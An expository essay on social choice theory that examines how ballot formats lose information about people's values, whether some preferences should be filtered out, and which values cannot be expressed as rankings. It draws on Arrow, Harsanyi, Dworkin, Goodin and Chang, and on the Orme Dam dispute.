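# What counts as a value when preferences are aggregated, and what a common voting format leaves out

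## Why does adding up people's values need a common format?

Social choice theory studies how a group can reach one decision from its members' separate votes, preferences or judgments. The Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda began it in the late eighteenth century with rival proposals for counting votes, and Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern mathematical form around 1950. Most models in the field start with opinions that already have the same format, usually a full ranking of the options. But people must first turn what matters to them into something a procedure can count. Voting theorists have paid less attention to this earlier step, as Goodin and List point out in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (2006).

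A small town that owns a stretch of riverbank, for example, could build a dam there, lay out a park, or leave the bank alone. The dam would stand on an old burial ground and displace some families; the park would do neither. Ana ranks the options by how much she would use them, with the park first, the dam's reservoir second, and the bare bank last. Bo thinks building on the burial ground is wrong whatever the gain. Carla prefers both the park and the untouched bank to the dam, but she cannot compare those two with each other. Dev thinks the people who live by the river should decide. Eli wants the dam only if the town rehouses the displaced families.

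All five people hold values, if a value is anything a person thinks makes an option better, worse, required or forbidden, whether or not a ranking could express it. A preference is narrower because it is one person's comparison of two options. Ana's preferences over all the pairs form an ordering, which is a ranking from best to worst that allows ties. Economists often use a number, called a utility, to represent how much a person wants an option or gains from it. If utility is ordinal, only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 is equivalent to 300, 2, 1. If it is cardinal, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter too.

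An aggregation rule turns everyone's inputs into one collective ranking or choice. The format is the set of messages a participant may submit, such as one name, a ranking, some points to hand out, or an "agree" or "disagree". *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) formally defines this as a "ballot type", which consists of all the ways a voter might fill in the ballot for a given list of options, together with the preferences a counter may read from each one. The definition has to include how ballots are read. On a ballot with three options, a cross beside "park" puts the park above the other two and leaves those two unranked against each other, but only because everyone has agreed to read crosses that way.

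### Arrow's framework

In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow began with a set of options, each a complete description of a possible state of society. Every person has an ordering of these options, written Rᵢ, where x Rᵢ y means that person i finds x at least as good as y. This ordering must be complete (for any x and y, x Rᵢ y or y Rᵢ x, or both) and transitive (if x Rᵢ y and y Rᵢ z, then x Rᵢ z). A profile is a list with one ordering per person. Arrow's aggregation rule, which he named a social welfare function, assigns to each profile one ordering R for society.

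In Arrow's framework, a person may order the options by "whatever standards he deems relevant", including a belief in equality, so Arrow described the inputs as people's values rather than their tastes. But each person's values must take the form of a complete ranking of the options. Carla doesn't have one, and Bo's values can be recorded only as a ranking with the dam at the bottom. Arrow also left out strength of feeling, because he thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense.

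Majority voting on each pair of options is the obvious rule to try, but it can produce a cycle, as Condorcet had already found. Suppose one voter ranks dam, park, bank, another ranks park, bank, dam, and a third ranks bank, dam, park. Two of the three prefer the dam to the park, two prefer the park to the bank, and two prefer the bank to the dam, so each option loses to another. Arrow saw the same pattern in then-recent votes in Congress on federal aid to schools, where the choices were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

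Arrow's theorem shows that the trouble is general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the now standard form. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule must accept any combination of individual orderings, always return an ordering, rank x above y whenever everyone does, and decide between x and y only by how people rank those two. The only rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships, in which society always shares one particular person's strict preferences. The economist Amartya Sen concluded that social decisions need richer inputs than orderings, though the welfare measures he had in mind would still take the same form for everyone.

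### Reasons for uniform inputs

One reason is fairness between voters. In 1952 Kenneth May listed four conditions that single out majority rule for a choice between two options. One of them, anonymity, requires that the outcome stay the same when voters swap ballots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains this as treating all voters equally. Voters can swap ballots only if they all choose from the same set of possible ballots. A town that took an essay from Bo and a single cross from Ana would be treating them differently before it counted any votes.

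Dev would dispute the condition itself, since he wants the riverside families to count for more. He has a respectable argument, because Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed that when some people have more at stake than others, weighting each vote in proportion to the voter's stake maximizes total utility. The same encyclopedia entry reports their result. Goodin and List defend May's conditions only for decisions with no acceptable asymmetry between voters. The town disagrees partly about whether the riverbank is such a decision, and using a uniform ballot settles that question against Dev before anyone votes.

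A public body that must pick one plan has to compare competing claims. Trainor observes in *Realms of Value* that natural resource policy makers do this routinely, although environmental values take many forms and do not all translate into one cardinal scale. In *Legally Mediated Identity*, the sociologist Wendy Espeland (1994) followed a case similar to the riverbank example. For more than forty years the Bureau of Reclamation, a US federal water agency, planned to build the Orme Dam where two rivers meet in Arizona. The reservoir would have flooded most of the small reservation of the Yavapai, a Native American people, including their cemetery. In 1978 the bureau began a new study, and its planners adopted a model that rated and weighted the social effects of every plan so that they could all be compared together.

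Espeland, who worked on that study for a year, says the planners wanted to bring the public's preferences into the decision and to have a record that opponents, other agencies and especially the courts could check. Ordinary paper ballots provide a simpler record of this kind, since anyone who doubts the result can recount the votes.

Convenience also matters. Goodin and List note that a single vote requires the least information from voters, and add that formats are hard to replace. A new ballot changes the rules for millions of voters, while a new way of counting changes them for perhaps a few hundred officials.

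### Many values, one message

A common format loses information because it maps many different values to one message. Let v stand for everything one person values about the decision, and m(v) for the message they submit. If someone else has different values v′ but m(v′) = m(v), every aggregation rule receives the same input from both people and has to treat them alike, so no rule can recover the difference between v and v′.

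Three options can be ordered in 13 ways if ties are allowed, but a single-choice ballot has only three names on it. Nine of the orderings have a clear favourite, so each name stands for three of them. The other four have a tie at the top, and a voter with one of those must pick arbitrarily or abstain. This counts only differences between orderings. If we also counted differences like Bo's reasons and Eli's condition, there would be no limit to the number of values behind each name.

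The lost information can decide the outcome. Suppose that 100 residents vote, 34 for the dam, 33 for the park and 33 for the bank. In one version of the town, all 66 who voted against the dam rank it last. Peter Fishburn used this pattern to criticise plurality rule, under which the option with the most votes wins. In another version, the same 66 people rank the dam second, and it would beat either alternative by 67 to 33. The ballot papers are identical in both versions, so a rule based on them alone must pick the same option each time. By the standard of majority comparison, that choice is wrong in at least one version, because the dam should lose in the first and win in the second.

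Goodin and List prove that if the ballot collects one vote per person, plurality rule is the only rule that satisfies May's conditions, extended to many options. They do not defend such ballots. Counting them never reveals a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but Goodin and List think the ballots hide this problem without solving it.

Outside knowledge can supply some of the missing information. Suppose the council knew that everyone in town ordered the options from less building to more (bank, park, dam) and liked options less the further they lay from their favourite. A vote for the bank would then imply the full ranking bank, park, dam, but a vote for the park would still leave bank and dam unranked. The extra information comes from the assumption, and if that assumption is false, the council has misread its voters' preferences.

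Formats differ in expressiveness, meaning how many different values they can distinguish, and that number depends on the options as well as the format. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023), a survey of methods by which residents vote on public spending, gives an example. On a knapsack ballot, each voter picks a set of projects that fits the budget, so if every project costs the whole budget, the voter can name only a favourite. The survey also reports an experiment by Fairstein, Benadè and Gal, who timed people on several formats and had them rate each from 1 to 5 for ease of use and for expressiveness.

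### Admission, encoding and compression

A value can drop out of a decision at three points, and the Orme Dam went through all of them.

A concern can count only if it is first admitted, and Arrow granted that deciding which preferences are relevant is itself a value judgment. During the first thirty years of planning, the bureau's reports on the dam did not mention the Yavapai. They began to do so only after the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to study the effects of their projects, and the bureau's first statement, in 1972, still left the Yavapai out. People may also withhold their own concerns. *When Values Conflict* describes participants in the dispute over another proposed American dam, at Tocks Island, who did not voice many of the concerns that moved them.

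Encoding concerns whether the format can express a concern at all. The bureau's model could register a loss only as a number relative to other numbers, but the Yavapai held that nothing could stand in for their land. The model also had no way to register their history. In 1875 soldiers had marched about 1,400 people, most of them Yavapai, some 200 miles in winter to another reservation. Building a dam or not would leave that past unchanged, and a factor that has the same value under every plan cancels out when the plans are compared. Espeland grants that analysts could allow for history by valuing the land more highly, and the study did give the land a large weight. She objects that a reader could not learn from the number what most Yavapai thought was important to know about them. So a failure of encoding need not push a decision the wrong way. The plan for the dam was eventually defeated,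 as Espeland recounts in *The Struggle for Water*.

Compression happens when a few messages or speakers stand in for many. The bureau's summary of social effects was essentially a weighted comparison of Indian and non-Indian relocations, so a few figures represented a community of roughly 400 people. Consultants had spoken for the same community in 1976, concluding that the Yavapai had survived earlier removals and would probably survive this one. Any delegate, human or software, can lose detail this way. In 1981, nearly 100 Yavapai walked 32 miles to the state capitol and handed the governor a scroll written on bark, which they chose because it would be hard for officials to file away.

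*Bureaucratizing Democracy, Democratizing Bureaucracy* (2000) finds that the decision models strictly controlled the terms in which groups could express themselves, but also brought the preferences of a wider range of groups into the bureau's decisions. Before the bureau used these models, its files had no record of the Yavapai's views for thirty years.

### Five residents and a single-choice ballot

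Suppose the town prints the three options on a slip of paper and lets each resident mark one with a cross. The marks below are plausible, but Bo, Carla and Dev could each have filled in their slips differently.

| Resident | Mark | Why | What the ballot leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | She would use it most | That she puts the dam second |
| Bo | Park | It spares the burial ground and looks likeliest to beat the dam | That he objects to one option on principle and has no favourite |
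| Carla | Park | She tossed a coin between park and bank | That she could not compare them |
| Dev | Park | He believes the riverside families want it | That he thinks the choice is theirs |
| Eli | Dam | He hopes that rehousing will follow | That without rehousing he opposes it |

The vote is four to one for the park. The four crosses for it look identical, but the people who made them would not all respond the same way if the facts changed. If surveyors found that the graves extended under the park, Bo would object and Ana might not. If the riverside families turned against the park, Dev would follow them. The council cannot tell from the tally which supporters the park would lose, and it may take Eli's cross as permission to build the dam without rehousing anybody.

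A full ranking would record Ana's preferences correctly. Bo could rank the dam last, but so could a neighbour who merely finds dams ugly, and the ranking wouldn't distinguish their objections. Carla would have to invent an order or declare a tie, and Dev could express no more than before. For Eli, the council could split the dam into two options, one with rehousing and one without. Arrow's framework allows this because his options are complete descriptions of society. But each additional yes-or-no condition doubles the number of versions, so ten conditions would require 1,024 versions of the dam on the ballot.

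## Should every preference count as a value?

Before designing its ballot, a council can ask whether every preference should count. A resident might want the park only because a neighbour he dislikes would hate it. He could mark that preference with a cross like any other, but whether the council should give it any weight is a moral question. Several writers have argued for excluding some preferences, but they disagree about which ones.

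### Tastes and values

Arrow distinguished a person's tastes from his values. His tastes rank social states by what he would personally consume in each. His values rank the same states after he has added his general standards of fairness, or perhaps his wish to outdo other people. Dev's deference to the riverside families would not be a value in this sense, since it ranks no options.

Arrow let individual orderings include both people's preferences about their own consumption and their wider values. Part of any social state is collective, such as city services or diplomacy, and a model in which people care only about their own goods can't help decide how to divide a nation's income between public and private spending. He also found the boundary between the two kinds of preference blurred. A person may enjoy a neighbour's well-kept lawn almost as much as her own, yet the market gives her no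 way to act on her enjoyment of the neighbour's.

Arrow also thought that the form of a preference could not settle whether it should count. Suppose one man dislikes factory smoke that ruins his grounds, and another is distressed that heathenism exists in Central Africa. Both men prefer some social states to others, and their rankings alone don't distinguish the two kinds of complaint. Arrow guessed that most Americans would count the first complaint and disregard the second, but that quite a few would do the opposite. He concluded that a general theory of social welfare had to include people's "values about values".

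Counting only tastes would not eliminate majority cycles either. Suppose three people who care only about their own money must divide 100 dollars. Plan A gives them 60, 40 and 0, plan B gives them 0, 60 and 40, and plan C gives them 40, 0 and 60. Two of the three prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C. Arrow thought inconsistent results were especially likely when people judge social states only by their own situation. The case for filtering preferences therefore needs a reason other than avoiding inconsistent results.

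### Harsanyi on malice and envy

The economist John Harsanyi defended a utilitarian theory in which social welfare depends on how far people get what they prefer. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he describes each person as having two sets of preferences. Personal preferences guide people's everyday behaviour and give extra weight to themselves, their family and their friends. Moral preferences are those they have in the perhaps rare moments when they give everyone's interests equal weight.

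Harsanyi proved a theorem linking personal and moral preferences. He assumed that both sets of preferences satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice under risk, and that person i morally prefers A to B whenever at least one person personally prefers A and nobody personally prefers B. Then i's moral ranking must follow a weighted sum, Wᵢ = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ, where Uⱼ is the utility function representing person j's personal preferences and every weight aⱼ is positive. If the ranking must also treat everyone symmetrically, the weights are equal.

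Before adding people's preferences to this sum, he replaced them with their "true" preferences, meaning those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. He then excluded any that came from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. In his view, utilitarian duties to other people rest on goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help him hurt another out of spite. The spiteful person stays in the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality has no claim to be considered.

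This exclusion does not follow from the theorem. Suppose a resident wants a bench moved to annoy a neighbour, and nobody else, including the neighbour, cares where it stands. One person prefers moving the bench and nobody prefers leaving it, so the unanimity assumption implies that moving it is better. Harsanyi has to exclude malicious preferences before he applies his axioms, and the axioms don't specify which preferences to exclude. He acknowledged this in a footnote on the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who had proposed respecting only legitimate interests. Nelson gave no clear criterion of legitimacy, and Harsanyi thought a satisfactory one would be a major step forward.

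Envy shows why a criterion is hard to find. A man with an income of 10 prefers a town where his neighbours have 20 to one where they have 30, although his own income is the same in both. He may be envious or he may believe in equality, and either motive would produce the same ranking. Harsanyi's list excludes envy but does not mention a belief in equality.

### Dworkin on external preferences

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what I do or get, from external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. BLTC Research's *Preference* gives these definitions from his book *Taking Rights Seriously*. Dworkin wanted utilitarian calculations to ignore external preferences, whether kind or cruel.

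Dworkin used the distinction in an argument about university admissions, published in The New York Review of Books in February 1976. In 1945 the University of Texas Law School had refused a black applicant named Sweatt under a state law that admitted only whites. In 1970 the University of Washington's law school rejected a Jewish applicant named DeFunis, whose scores would have won him a place if he had belonged to one of several minority groups that the school favoured. Dworkin thought that Washington could defend its policy by pointing to the gain to the community as a whole, but that Texas might have defended segregation in the same way. Law firms needed more white lawyers and might have lost business if they had hired black lawyers, and donations from former students might have fallen if the school had admitted black students.

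Dworkin therefore needed a reason to accept one calculation of the general welfare and reject the other. He started from what he called a right to treatment as an equal, meaning a right to the same concern and respect as anyone else, though not always to the same share. A calculation that adds external preferences can violate this right by counting some people's interests twice. It counts a favoured person's wish once as her own and again through everyone who wants it granted, while other people's contempt partly cancels a despised person's wish.

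Some preferences are hard to classify as either personal or external. A Texas firm that hired only white lawyers to keep its clients was protecting its own income, so its preference seemed personal, but it existed only because of the clients' prejudice. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) treats personal preferences based on external ones under a separate heading. A filter that checked only whether a preference concerned the voter's own life would let the firm's preference through.

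### Goodin on laundering

The political theorist Robert Goodin, who defended plurality rule with List, hoped to find grounds for exclusion inside people's own preferences. He called this "laundering preferences", which is also the title of his chapter in *Shaping public policies*. He contrasted input filters, which refuse to count certain preferences, with output filters, which take certain options off the table whatever support they have. Constitutional rights mostly work as output filters. (Sen's liberal paradox concerns a further difficulty, that even very modest rights can conflict with unanimous preferences.)

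Goodin preferred input filters because a state insults citizens when it counts other people's wish to degrade them, even if a right later blocks the result. Output filters can also be crude. After the town removes an option, malice can still influence the choice among the rest, and residents who had decent reasons for wanting the removed option can no longer choose it.

He offered several grounds for input filters:

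- People's choices may misrepresent their preferences, for instance when they choose in ignorance.
- People might agree to give up their meddlesome preferences on condition that everyone else does the same.
- People have preferences about their own preferences, as when a smoker wishes that she did not want to smoke.
- Some wishes conflict with others that a person has not acknowledged. A driver who refuses to wear a seat belt usually has plans that require him to stay alive.
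- The reason for adding up preferences at all is sympathy, as Harsanyi argued, and sympathy gives no reason to satisfy sadism.

Goodin extended the point about unacknowledged wishes to the sadist. A sadist enjoys humiliating people more than kicking dogs because society recognises that people have dignity. Goodin inferred that the sadist's own preferences imply that public policy should protect everyone's dignity. This does not seem to follow, because the sadist may need his victims to have a certain standing without wanting the law to protect them from him.

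*Consistency between tastes and values* (Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy, 2000) proposes a formal test for judging a person's taste by the person's own values. Her taste is consistent with her values if, were everyone to share it, the aggregation rule she considers fair would produce a social ranking she finds morally acceptable. The paper gives the example of Bob, a legislator who campaigns against illegal immigration but employs an illegal immigrant as a babysitter. If everyone shared Bob's taste in babysitters, and the law followed everyone's tastes as he thinks it should, the country would adopt the liberal policy he opposes.

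The test shows that Bob is inconsistent, but it doesn't show whether he should dismiss the babysitter or change his politics. A consistent misanthrope would pass the test, because he would accept the world that would result if everyone were malicious. Gravel and colleagues noted that several philosophers and economists wanted to launder preferences, but that none had proposed a systematic procedure.

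### A pool or a theatre

An example adapted from one of Dworkin's shows how far these filters differ. Five residents must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Two want to use the pool and two want to use the theatre. The fifth would use neither, but she votes for the pool because she thinks swimmers are more deserving people than theatregoers. The pool wins 3 to 2, but without her vote the result would be a tie.

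For Dworkin, her vote is a clear case of double counting. It puts three votes behind the interests of two swimmers, or one and a half each, while each theatregoer has one, so the theatregoers lose because she thinks less of them.

Sen gave a different reason for caution in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", which distinguished sympathy from commitment. If I act to stop another person's suffering because it upsets me, I act from sympathy, and my own welfare improves when the suffering ends. If the suffering leaves me no worse off but I act to stop it because I think it is wrong, I act from commitment. Someone acting from commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for herself, so an observer cannot infer her welfare from her choice.

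Suppose each swimmer would gain 10 units of welfare from the pool and each theatregoer 10 from the theatre. If the fifth resident is fond of the swimmers and would gain 1 unit from their enjoyment, the pool is worth 21 units and the theatre 20. If she votes for the pool purely from commitment and gains nothing herself, each is worth 20. The ballots are the same in both cases, so a council that treated her vote as evidence of her welfare would be right only in the first.

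Her reason matters just as much when applying the filters. The table applies Harsanyi's and Dworkin's definitions to five reasons she might have for voting for the pool.

| Her reason | Harsanyi | Dworkin |
|---|---|---|
| She hopes to sell ice cream to the swimmers | Counts | Counts |
| She is fond of the swimmers and happy when they are | Counts, since personal preferences need not be selfish | Does not count |
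| She thinks swimmers more deserving | Unclear: she may bear no malice, but she is not impartial | Does not count |
| She wants the theatregoers to lose | Does not count | Does not count |
| She believes justice requires spending on health before art | Not part of the sum if impartial, since it is then a moral preference | Does not count as a vote, but the council may weigh the argument |

Harsanyi and Dworkin agree about the ice cream and the spite but disagree about affection. Harsanyi treats it as an ordinary part of people's personal preferences, while Dworkin excludes it because it gives popular people an advantage.

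### Moral convictions as external preferences

The most serious objection to Dworkin's filter is that it would remove many moral convictions, since these are very often preferences about other people's lives. In the riverbank case, the filter would keep Ana's wish to use the park but remove Bo's objection to building on other people's graves, Dev's view that the riverside families should decide, and Eli's condition that the town rehouse those families. It would therefore remove much of what Arrow added to tastes to get values.

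A reader named Michael Winger put a version of this objection to Dworkin, pointing out that the case for a welfare programme or any form of charity must depend on external preferences. Dworkin replied in The New York Review of Books in July 1976. He objected to the argument that a policy is right because many people hold a certain external preference, not to external preferences as such, and added that nobody could be a liberal without some. An official may defend a welfare programme by arguing directly that fairness requires it, which Dworkin called an ideal argument. Opponents can then dispute whether the argument is sound. The number of people who already believe that fairness requires the programme affects its chance of acceptance, but does not make the programme more or less just.

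On this view, the council should listen to Bo's argument about the burial ground and ignore how many people share it. This is coherent, but somebody still has to decide whether the argument is sound. If the council decides, residents' convictions matter only to the extent that they persuade the council. If the residents vote, the number who agree with Bo matters again.

Harsanyi could reply that moral preferences should not be inputs, because they are judgments about how to combine everyone's personal preferences. He also expected people who agreed on the facts, including how to compare different people's utilities, to have the same moral preferences. He therefore thought that most moral and political disagreement among people of goodwill came from different forecasts. This reply works for residents whose morality consists in giving everybody's interests equal weight, but not for Bo, who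 could agree with Ana on every consequence of the dam and still disagree with her about whether the town may build on graves.

Goodin would expect voters to bring such convictions with them. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter gains little by voting selfishly and may as well take a moral stand. He cites anthropologists who watched Thai villages decide on public works. Villagers often didn't vote as they had said they would, and community-oriented values became more important as the discussion went on. He also cites research which found that American voters reward politicians for national prosperity rather than for improvements in the voters' own finances. That evidence is weaker, because a selfish voter might also treat the national economy as the best sign of a competent government. Goodin also concedes that the researchers did not share his explanation.

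If Goodin is right that people suppress their private wishes in collective decisions and express their public-spirited ones, his laundering and Dworkin's filter work in opposite directions. Goodin welcomes this tendency, although he would still remove malevolent wishes. Dworkin counts only personal preferences when calculating the general welfare. In the pool vote, four residents voted for their own enjoyment, and Dworkin would discard the vote of the only resident who was thinking about anybody else.

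The conflict is less sharp if they have different tasks in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between using aggregation to vote and using it to help a planner evaluate options for society. A planner who wants to know which building would do people more good has a reason to discount the fifth resident's vote, since it may reveal nothing about her welfare. An election also gives her a say because she is a member of the town, and discarding her ballot because of her reasons takes that say away. Goodin insists that laundering excludes no one, since it still counts some of each person's preferences. But when a resident has only one vote on one question, discarding it leaves none of her preferences counted.

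### Filtering when the ballot gives no reasons

All of these filters depend on the fifth resident's reasons, but a ballot marked with a cross, a ranking or a score would not record them, just as Bo's ballot did not record his. Goodin blamed this on the usual models of collective choice, which reduce a person's preferences to an ordering and discard the reasons for it. To use Harsanyi's true preferences, the council would need to know even more, including what each resident would want if she were well informed and reasoned carefully.

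The council could ask for reasons along with votes, as some consultations do. But once residents know that certain reasons disqualify a vote, they have a motive to give different ones. The fifth resident could claim that she was thinking of learning to swim. The council could not easily check such claims, so honest residents would lose their votes more often than dishonest ones.

Dworkin proposed using rights, rather than screening ballots, to prohibit decisions that seem likely in advance to result from external preferences. In a passage that Goodin quotes, he called it futile to instruct legislators to ignore their constituents' external preferences, because voters would replace any legislator who obeyed. Using rights this way is an output filter, which requires a judgment about a type of decision rather than about each voter's motives. That judgment can still be wrong. A town that banned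 all votes between sports and the arts because some residents despise actors would also prevent the four who only want somewhere to swim or see a play from voting on it.

Goodin's own practical proposal is modest. The British House of Commons and the American Congress already restrict what members may say in debate, for example by forbidding them to abuse one another personally, and he would extend this protection to citizens. Members could no longer defend a bill on openly racist grounds in the chamber. He accepted that they could still introduce and pass the bill, and that their votes could still reflect their constituents' wishes exactly. The gain would be that the legislature no longer officially recognized the insult.

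## Which values cannot be written as a ranking of outcomes?

Suppose the council stops screening motives and counts anything residents care about, as long as they can write it as a ranking of the possible results. A ranking fully captures what Ana cares about. Bo's prohibition, Carla's inability to compare, Dev's view about who should decide and Eli's condition all fit a ranking badly, each for a different reason. Philosophers and economists have found ways to rewrite some of these values as rankings and to handle others outside the ballot, and a few of these methods are good enough for some decisions.

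### Constraints

The usual examples of constraints are bans on lying, torture and killing the innocent. *Deontology* distinguishes them from duties to particular people, such as friends or people one has made promises to, because constraints protect everybody. Some defenders treat the bans as absolute, as Catholic moral theology traditionally did for intentionally killing an innocent person, while others allow exceptions to prevent a catastrophe.

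Constraints differ from ordinary goals because they give each person a separate aim. Suppose a guard can stop a gunman from killing two innocent people only by killing an innocent bystander. If the aim were to have as few killings as possible, the guard should kill the bystander. Someone who accepts an absolute constraint against killing innocent people thinks the guard should not, even though the gunman's killings will also be wrong, because the guard's own aim should be to kill no innocent person. Philosophers call such a principle agent-relative, whereas an agent-neutral principle gives everyone the same aim.

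In *Structures of normative theories* (1993), James Dreier proposed turning constraints into rankings by counting whatever a moral theory considers relevant about an act as part of the act's consequences. This is possible because an outcome can contain everything that would be true if someone did the act, including the act itself. If breaking promises is wrong, then a broken promise makes an outcome worse, and no amount of other good can make up for it if the wrong is absolute. Philosophers call this method consequentializing, after consequentialism, the view that an act is right when no available act has a better outcome. Douglas Portmore argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that the method works for any plausible moral theory.

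However, penalising broken promises is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the case of Abe, who could prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking one of his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, so if the ranking only penalises broken promises, Abe should break his, which conflicts with common sense. Defenders of the recipe therefore usually give each person a separate ranking. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should rank keeping his word while the others break theirs above breaking his while they keep theirs.

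That may be a sound account of what Abe ought to do, but it works badly on a shared ballot. Suppose all three men believe that a person must not break a promise even to stop others from breaking theirs, and each votes on these two outcomes using his private ranking. Abe votes for the outcome in which he keeps his promise. Bert and Carl vote for the other one, in which they keep theirs. The group chooses, two to one, the outcome in which Abe breaks his promise, although all three believe it would be wrong for him to break it. The split vote also makes it look as though the men disagree about morality when they don't.

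Campbell Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, explains why no single ranking could have served them. He represents a moral theory by a function R. For a person i facing a set of outcomes A, Rᵢ(A) contains the outcomes that i may permissibly bring about. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete, transitive ranking whose top-ranked outcomes are always the permitted ones. Brown proves that this holds if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

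- **Agent neutrality:** Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A) for any two people, so what is permitted does not depend on who is choosing.
- **No moral dilemmas:** Rᵢ(A) is never empty, so there is always something a person may do.
- **Dominance:** if x is permitted and y forbidden in one choice, the same person may not choose y in any other choice where x is available.

Agent-relative constraints violate agent neutrality, because Abe and Bert must choose differently from the same pair of outcomes. Brown considers the reply that they share one aim, just as two runners both aim to win a race. A ranking would then have to order combinations of an outcome and a person, such as "the first outcome, for Abe". But the theory doesn't require any particular ranking of the first outcome for Abe against the second outcome for Bert, because nobody chooses between those. If one such ranking fits the theory, many do. Brown concludes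 that there is no single good for everyone to maximize. A council counting ballots would need those missing comparisons to weigh Abe's claim against Bert's.

Many public prohibitions avoid this difficulty. If the objection is to what the town does, the town is the only agent involved, and everyone who shares the objection can share a ranking with the forbidden option at the bottom. But the ranking doesn't express the force of the objection. S. Andrew Schroeder observes in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that an absolute constraint against lying becomes, roughly, an infinite penalty on one's own lies. A ballot could hardly offer infinite penalties, since one voter could then veto any option, and if voters vetoed different options, the council couldn't compare those options' totals. On a scale from 0 to 10, a prohibition can count for at most ten points. If one voter gives a dam 0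 and a park 10 because the dam would desecrate graves, and another gives the reverse scores because he likes water-skiing, their votes cancel out.

Theories with several absolute bans can also produce moral dilemmas, in which every option violates at least one ban. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies. Dreier rejects theories with such dilemmas as implausible. Martin Peterson would instead use a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that each option ranks below another. Arrow's framework does not allow an individual to submit a circular ranking. A voter who thinks every option is wrong therefore has to put at least one on top, and the council will read this as support. Adding a line for "none of these" would be a small change and would fix most of this problem.

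Dominance fails for people who want something good enough instead of the best. Brown's example is a theory that permits any outcome with at least 80 per cent of the highest well-being available. If the options are worth 120, 100 and 80, the theory permits the first two and forbids the 80. If the 120 is replaced with a 60, the theory permits the 80, even though the 100 is available in both cases. A council that collected such a person's verdicts on one set of options could not work out what he would accept from another.

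The best argument for the recipe is that a council making a single decision may need only each person's verdict on the options in front of it. Some of the recipe's supporters go further and hold that two theories with the same verdicts differ only in notation, like 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit. Schroeder doubts this, since theories also explain why acts are wrong. He grants that a common format helps people state their differences precisely, but he thinks it also affects which differences they notice. Suppose a doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. Many believers in constraints would say that her act is wrong even though it has a better result than the permitted alternatives. A single ranking that includes the constraint puts her act just below the least good permitted act, alongside giving slightly too little to charity, and so doesn't show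 what is distinctive about it.

Schroeder finds a similar effect in health economics. In its simplest form, cost-effectiveness analysis adds up health gains without regard to who receives them. Economists have many ways to account for distribution but rarely use them in actual studies, even when they agree that distribution matters. In 1996 Christopher Murray proposed adjusting the disability-adjusted life year, a common measure of population health, only where people had reached a consensus after deliberation. He cited much evidence that most people care about distribution, but left distribution out of the measure because the evidence conflicted and the basis for the concern was contentious. The format could have included this value, but only those who wanted to include it had to prove their case.

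Some values may not concern outcomes at all. A Kantian may judge the principle on which a person acts, whatever follows from it. Schroeder also cites Frances Kamm, who bases constraints on people's inviolability, meaning that it is impermissible to violate them. Even an act that violates someone can't change whether she has this status. Inviolability is therefore the same under every option, like the Yavapai's history in the Orme Dam study, and makes no difference when results are compared. Paul Hurley argues in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) that the recipe fails for standard versions of both Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics.

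### Incomparability

Some people cannot rank two options even when both are permitted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes a weak and a strong sense in which values can lack a common measure. In the weak sense, they share no cardinal scale, so a person may know that oatmeal is a better breakfast than cereal without being able to say how much better. She can still rank them. In the strong sense, which the philosopher Joseph Raz and others use, a person cannot rank the options at all.

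In *The Possibility of Parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang gives everyday examples, such as choosing between a career in accounting and one in skydiving, or between spending a Sunday afternoon at a museum and hiking in the woods. Each option is better in some respects, and there may be no obvious way to say which is better overall, so the two may seem tied.

Raz and Chang reject that description, using the small-improvement argument. Suppose Nadia finds neither the museum nor the hike better, but prefers the museum with free coffee to the museum alone. If the museum and the hike were equally good, the museum with free coffee would have to be better than the hike. But she still can't say that it is. So the museum and the hike are not equally good, and none of the three standard relations (better, worse, equal) holds between them.

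*Parity of Value* (2007) sets out Chang's version of the argument. She compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creative genius, then imagines a slightly better Mozart. Raz takes such cases to show that the two are incomparable, but Chang thinks they are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". To argue for this, she introduces Talentlessi, a very bad composer clearly worse than Michelangelo. If Talentlessi improves in small steps until he is as good as Mozart, no single step seems large enough to make him incomparable with Michelangelo, so she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. This resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, so it may deserve the same suspicion.

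Another objection is that "better" may be vague. Nicolas Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the small-improvement argument fails to distinguish incomparability from this vagueness. A ballot designer does not have to settle the dispute, because under all of these accounts, Nadia has not said that the museum and the hike are equally good.

Recording a tie for Nadia can change a decision. Suppose that in a club of 100 members, 48 prefer the hike, 42 prefer the museum, and ten are like Nadia. If those ten write down a tie, the hike wins 48 to 42 and the false report does no harm. Then the museum offers free coffee. Everyone likes free coffee, so the organisers infer that the ten members recorded as indifferent now prefer the museum, and they announce that it has won 52 to 48. But the coffee has not changed anyone's mind about which outing to choose.

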